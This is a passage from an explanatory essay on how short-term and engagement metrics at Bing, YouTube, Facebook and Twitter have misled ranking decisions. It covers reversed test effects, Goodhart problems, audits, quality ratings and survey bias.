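This is good evidence about the average test, and a reason to worry less that short-term metrics are misleading. But the experts mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision, which is easier than estimating the size of an effect. They also listed three areas where reversals are more common: changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. The first is an important exception for recommenders, and Facebook, YouTube and Bing have all recorded reversals of this kind. Even if only one test in a thousand produced a reversal, a large platform would see between 10 and 100 a year.

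A long-term goal does not always have a simple short-term version. Few people book a second holiday within two weeks of the first, so a travel site needs other signs of interest. Ad networks have a similar problem where data loss is worst. A network that no longer receives a shop's purchases cannot use the method experts prefer, which is to treat early purchases as a surrogate for later ones.

The archive of long tests is also small and unrepresentative. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually stop a test early when the effect is very large, especially when the change is an obvious failure. Companies reserve many of the longest tests for their most important features. A surrogate may therefore have predicted well for successful changes but hardly been tested on harmful ones. Short tests also over-represent the most active users, because someone who visits once a month may not appear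 in a one-week test. The experts say systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce.

Almost all the public evidence in this area comes from services with user accounts. Netflix and Pandora could follow the same people for months because their users logged in. On a website without accounts, the test may assign returning visitors to the other version once their cookies disappear. The two groups then become more alike, and a lasting effect will seem to fade.

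Even a surrogate with an excellent record can fail once people start trying to improve it. A workshop participant gave the example of a metric that measures activity seven days after a change. In past tests, changes that raised activity on day 7 may also have raised it on day 60. But a team that has to improve the metric can send everyone a notification every seven days. The metric then rises whether or not people like the app, as page views did in the earlier example of causal Goodhart effects. Checking the past tests would not have revealed this problem, because none of them included such a notification.

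Sigerson and colleagues advise companies to use a surrogate only for tests similar to those used to validate it, and to keep running at least a few long experiments. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because a team under pressure to raise a seven-day metric has good reason to try changes that nobody has tested for longer than a week.

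## Platform records of metrics that misled despite ample data

A metric can mislead even when the data behind it is complete. For example, a team can raise a seven-day metric by sending weekly notifications, even if it has perfect data on its users. Search engines and social networks log almost everything people do on their own services, yet company papers, leaked documents and outside audits describe several cases in which a metric rose while the service got worse.

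### Worse search results at Bing

The best-documented cases come from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose main goals included raising its share of all web searches and its revenue per search. A bug in one experiment gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now more useful relative to the results.

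Judged by those two numbers, Bing should have kept the bug. To explain the problem, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

$$\text{queries}=\text{users}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

Total queries on Bing can rise even when people use it less often. The total depends on the number of users, the sessions per user and the queries per session, where a session is a run of searches that ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test cannot measure growth in the number of users, because the experimenters decide how many people enter each group. More sessions per user is a good sign, since satisfied people come back. More queries per session often means that people are struggling, although fewer can mean that they have given up. If sessions per user fall by 2% and queries per session rise by 12%,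 total queries rise by about 10%. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of how it judged experiments.

Microsoft researchers also made search results worse on purpose. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day test in early 2011 with 2.2 million users, about half of whom got results from an older, weaker ranking model. On the first day, these users made 3.66 different queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the other group, a statistically significant difference. Their number of sessions also rose for three days, though by little enough to be chance. It then began to fall, and the fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant.

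The number of days on which people searched fell by only 0.3% on average, because many common searches still had the same top results. Song and colleagues therefore looked separately at about 5,000 people in the test group who first made one of the worst-affected searches after the third week. Their daily sessions fell by about 5% within days and by as much as 20% later. They also stopped trusting Bing with difficult questions, and searches for a site they already had in mind, such as "facebook", grew from about 40% of their queries to as much as 64%.

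Bing had a short-term measure that would have led to the right conclusion. The share of queries that led to a click and at least 30 seconds on the chosen page fell as soon as the results got worse, so better use of the existing data would have been enough in this case.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In early 2011, YouTube's recommender maximised clicks, and views surged. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) reports that engineers then studied viewers' behaviour and found that many hopped quickly from one video to the next. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about the fight. YouTube counted each such video as a success, even though the viewer was frustrated after several of them.

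Some video makers exploited the metric. The "Reply Girls" did so by posting irrelevant videos, as WNYC Studios discussed in an interview with Cristos Goodrow, who ran YouTube's search and recommendations. YouTube joked about cleavage in thumbnails when it explained in 2012 why it was changing the metric.

On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Views fell by about 20% in a day, and one man who made misleading videos told YouTube's Cristos Goodrow that he would have to go back to work. According to Business Insider, just as many people kept visiting the site, and watch time rose significantly.

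This is good evidence that clicks had been a poor metric, but weaker evidence that viewers became happier. YouTube changed the system for everyone and has not published a randomised comparison. Watch time was also both the new target and the main sign of success. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) lists the switch to watch time as a long-term gain in retention, meaning that more people kept using YouTube. But the post by Goodrow that it cites mentions only the fall in views.

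In 2012, YouTube reasoned that people who watched more were happier with what they found. In 2021, Goodrow wrote on YouTube's blog that "not all watchtime is equal", and that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Watch time fixed the worst fault of clicks as a metric, but it still could not distinguish the videos people valued from those they regretted.

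### Effects that reversed after months

The Bing test lasted nearly seven weeks. Some reversals take longer to appear, and companies find them by keeping a holdout, a random group of users who go without a change long after everyone else has it. In the table, the first and third cases come from Cunningham and colleagues and the second from Sigerson and colleagues.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
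|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality signals from some users' feeds | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |

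A quality signal is a score for an item that doesn't depend on who is looking at it. In Facebook's test, the signals that mattered most identified clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show ads. A team that had to raise activity within a month would have had a good reason to delete those signals. The two-selves model could explain what happened later, because people may click on impulse and still decide to visit less often.

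Similarly, a notification may bring someone back today but make the next one easier to ignore. Meta (2022) later changed how Instagram chose whom to notify. A model based on click rates favours people who would have opened the app anyway. The new model was designed to select notifications that would make a difference, the same distinction as between buyers and incremental customers. Instagram could then send far fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

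The public records of these cases have gaps. The one-month result for Facebook's quality signals comes from a leaked document, and the two-year result comes from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues do not give the size of the later drop. For the tabloid videos, the 0.5% fall over three weeks comes from a book that quotes Goodrow. In his own post for YouTube, Goodrow reports only that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Both could be true, but the matching size of the two changes may also mean that one account contains a mistake.

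These cases are famous partly because such reversals are rare. Even when a platform improves the quality of its content, any loss of engagement may last. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes a field experiment that reduced the toxic content people saw. Participants spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and saw and clicked on fewer ads. A platform that wants a less toxic feed can't count on recovering the lost ad revenue later.

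### Facebook's points for comments and reshares

In 2017, Facebook's staff saw that people were engaging less. That December they planned a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, according to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took account of how close the people involved were. Facebook began ranking posts with it in early 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between people and improve their well-being, The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported.

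To help choose the points, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. But even if a comment from a friend can mean a lot to someone, the number of comments may not be a good guide to which news articles to promote.

Early results looked harmless or slightly positive. In a 2018 holdout test, MSI raised the number of people who reported the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people who had the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. If the groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any average effect was likely very small.

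The trouble came from the people who wrote the posts. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that his company's articles on self-care and animals were struggling to get attention. A year after the launch, Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reported that the tracking company NewsWhip had found articles on divisive topics doing better. Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage. In memos quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, they wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". The public learned of the memos in 2021, when The Wall Street Journal obtained them. By then, Facebook had stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

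A holdout test can easily miss this kind of damage. If a newspaper writes angrier headlines because the new formula rewards them, its followers in the holdout group see those headlines too. The harm then affects both groups, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. The well-being survey is therefore good evidence about the effect of reordering a given set of posts, but provides little evidence about the effect of changing what people post.

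Facebook defended the 2018 change and argued that partisan divisions predated it, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. That may be true of the country's politics, but it doesn't explain why publishers told Facebook they were changing their posts in response to the ranking.

Leaked memos are a selective source, because people who leak documents tend to choose the alarming ones and memos often record one team's view before others have replied. In *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021), Facebook complained that the newspaper had left out the company's response to another set of findings, including nearly ten tools for managing time and notifications. But a company's own publications are selective too. The Integrity Institute, a group that studies social platforms, notes that Facebook began publishing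 its most-viewed posts after a journalist's daily lists had embarrassed it. The institute suggests that a random sample of 10,000 views a week would be more informative than a top 20, which a company could easily make look better.

### An outside audit of Twitter

Outside researchers can avoid some of this selection by collecting their own data. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023, before it became X. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. It covered the page during collection so that participants didn't see the ranked tweets before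 rating them. Participants then rated the tweets from both lists, mixed together in random order.

The table gives the difference between the two lists, in standard deviations. A positive number means that the engagement-based list scored higher.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
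| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

If each measure follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both lists, a random tweet from the engagement-based list would be angrier than one from the other list about 63% of the time. A random political tweet from the engagement-based list would be more welcome than one from the other list about 45% of the time.

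People slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose overall, but they did not prefer its political choices. Twitter's internal tests had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. A company that looked only at those tests would not have noticed the problem with political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's list, mainly because fewer came from the other political side and fewer were hostile towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may give them a calmer feed that also favours their own political side more. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced the amount of hostile content without this side effect.

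The third list is only a rough guide to what a platform could do, because it drew on about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit also measured reactions to single tweets rather than lasting changes in opinion. Using its comparison list may understate the effect of engagement ranking, since people choose whom to follow partly from what the ranking shows them, and writers learn what it promotes.

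Chronological feeds aren't clearly better than ranked ones. When some users were given chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, while the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the normal feeds used quality signals as well as predicted engagement, so this result doesn't show that engagement ranking alone keeps out untrustworthy sources.

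More recent work supports the audit's main finding. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) reports on a *PNAS* study which found that X's feed puts engagement ahead of users' values and shows more "ragebait" to self-identified Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month test with about 20 million posts that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed using the platform. The test was too short to detect a change like the one in Facebook's two-year holdout.

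### Quality ratings

To get quality scores for billions of items, platforms ask people to rate a small sample and train a model to predict their ratings. YouTube's raters judge, for example, whether a video delivers what it promises, how much expertise its subject requires and the speaker's reputation. The model then scores every video, and YouTube promotes or demotes news and information based on these scores. Goodrow says YouTube doesn't rely on viewers here because some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat.

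Platforms disagree about whether low-quality content attracts more engagement. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they later say they dislike it. YouTube says it has no evidence that such "borderline" videos are more engaging on average.

It is hard to tell from the logs alone whether engagement and quality are negatively related. Suppose a feed shows only posts whose engagement and quality scores add up to a high total. Any poor-quality post that gets in must have a very high engagement score, so the two scores will look negatively related among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated among all posts. Many participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper still believed that the negative relationship was real and large, especially for politics and health.

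Companies can also optimise their systems for the ratings used to judge them. A slide from the US Department of Justice's antitrust case against Google, headed "Teaching to the Test" (US Department of Justice, 2023), lists six components of Google's search engine that Google trained or tuned on its own quality ratings, and notes that Bing did not train on them. If Google scores better than Bing on those ratings, part of its lead may come from this training and tuning. Google could still be the better search engine, but the ratings are no longer a neutral way to compare the two.

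The variety of people who respond well to an item is a cheaper signal of its quality. An internal Facebook study found that comments with support from across the political spectrum were generally better than those with support from one side. X uses the same idea to choose which Community Notes corrections to display.

### Satisfaction surveys

A platform can also ask people directly, as YouTube does when it asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube counts the time spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. Since most viewings have no rating, YouTube uses the ratings it has to train a model that can predict how anyone would rate any video, based on data about the viewer, the video and what the viewer did. The ranking formula can use this prediction alongside the predicted probability of a click.

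One platform told the workshop that these predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. In the earlier example of picking the best of 1,000 items, that correlation yields an item about 0.65 standard deviations better than average, whereas perfect predictions would yield one 3.24 standard deviations better. The true correlation may be somewhat higher because people's answers are noisy. For example, someone may give the same item four stars today and five tomorrow.

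A more stubborn problem is that most people ignore surveys. Let $Y$ be 1 if a viewer is satisfied and 0 otherwise, let $R$ be 1 if the viewer answers the survey and 0 otherwise, and let $x$ stand for everything in the model's inputs. The model learns the satisfaction of people who answer, so its error is

$$E[Y\mid x,R=1]-E[Y\mid x]=P(R=0\mid x)\,\big(E[Y\mid x,R=1]-E[Y\mid x,R=0]\big)$$

The error is the share of people who don't answer, multiplied by the gap in satisfaction between people who do and people who don't. If 5% of viewers answer, for example, the error is 95% of that gap.

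| Video | Satisfied, among those who answer | Satisfied, among the rest | Satisfied, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| Prank | 85% | 60% | 61% |

A model trained on the survey answers will rank the prank video first, because its fans respond and other viewers dismiss the survey. If this bias raised every video's score by the same amount, the scores would be too high but the ranking would be right.

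YouTube checks the model against survey answers held back from training. This catches many errors, but not bias from who chooses to respond, since the held-back answers also come from people who chose to. As with modelled conversions, more data from the same sort of people would not help. A platform could instead pay a random sample of viewers to answer and see whether their ratings differ from those of people who responded by choice.

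Surveys still have an advantage over likes and comments. A platform can survey a random sample of users, whereas a small group of very active users produces most of the engagement, and some of those users are trying to influence the ranking.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Users rate nearly everything as "worth your time", so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms sometimes choose a question because its results justify a decision they have already made. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

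When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models also correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence of this.

Surveys about satisfaction with the whole platform are less useful for everyday decisions, because even large ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A test needs about 6,300 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01.

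### Buttons that few people press

Explicit feedback, such as a "see less" button, can be collected without a survey, but on most platforms only a few percent of people use such controls. Defaults affect their use more than preferences do. When Meta let people hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

Even if few people press a feedback button, a model can learn from those presses and help everyone. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of posts to predict which posts people would dislike. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. The people who press the button may notice less benefit. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, heard from many YouTube users who kept getting unwanted videos after following YouTube's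 advice for avoiding them.

### What platforms say they optimise now

*To answer critics, YouTube tries a new metric* (The Star, 2019) reported that YouTube had two new internal metrics. One measured all the time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments, and the other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify more constructive viewing. YouTube had not yet decided how the second would work, although Fortune (2019) reported that the company used such metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff.

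YouTube now talks mostly about viewer satisfaction. In 2025, a YouTube representative named Beaupré said the company was trying to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do, Search Engine Journal reported. But YouTube says its recommender follows no set formula, and it hasn't publicly explained how much weight a predicted survey answer gets relative to a predicted hour of viewing.

According to *Wolk's Week in Review*, YouTube changed the view counts it shows creators in 2026. It began to count a view from a video's first frame, as Instagram and TikTok already did, and kept its older, stricter count as a measure of "engagement". The change concerns public statistics and need not affect recommendations, but a rise in views in 2026 may reflect the new definition.

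X is easier to check because it has published the weights it puts on predicted reactions. According to WIRED, Meta has worked with academics on a version of Facebook's feed that responds to volunteers' direct feedback over several months.

### Which signals survive a loss of tracking

Most of these signals come from the platform itself, so Apple's tracking prompt or a ban on third-party cookies would leave them largely intact. They are more vulnerable when the platform can't recognise returning visitors.

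| Signal | Without other companies' data | Without recognising returning visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Quality ratings | Mostly survive | Survive |
| Survey answers about an item | Survive | Survive, but predictions become less personal |
| "See less" and similar buttons | Survive | Totals survive, but each person's choices are lost |
| Variety of people who like an item | Survives | Mostly lost |
| Sessions per user | Survive | Lost |

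Quality ratings are the most robust to the loss of behavioural data, because a model can rate a video without any data on who is watching. The exceptions are quality signals that use traffic from outside the platform. Facebook, for example, has compared a website's popularity on Facebook with its popularity elsewhere to find sites that depend on viral posts.

A model that predicts survey ratings needs a viewer's history to predict that they will enjoy a video that bores most people. Without that history, the model can still learn which videos people generally rate highly, so its predictions become something like a quality score.

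Sessions per user, the measure Bing chose after its bug, is the most exposed to data loss. If people clear their cookies, one loyal user looks like several who never came back. Song and colleagues tested a partial substitute, a model that predicts whether someone will search more or less in the following week. It was right 72% of the time for people with three weeks of history and 69% of the time for a broader group with only one week. Clicks and session length were among the most useful inputs, while the number of sessions alone did little better than chance. A search engine with short histories can still get some warning that people are about to leave, although training the model required following people for at least two weeks.

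None of this replaces the purchase records that an ad network loses. The network could ask Ana whether she liked the shoe shop's ad, and raters could judge whether the ad was honest. Either might improve the network's ads, but a pleasant, honest ad can still fail to sell any shoes.
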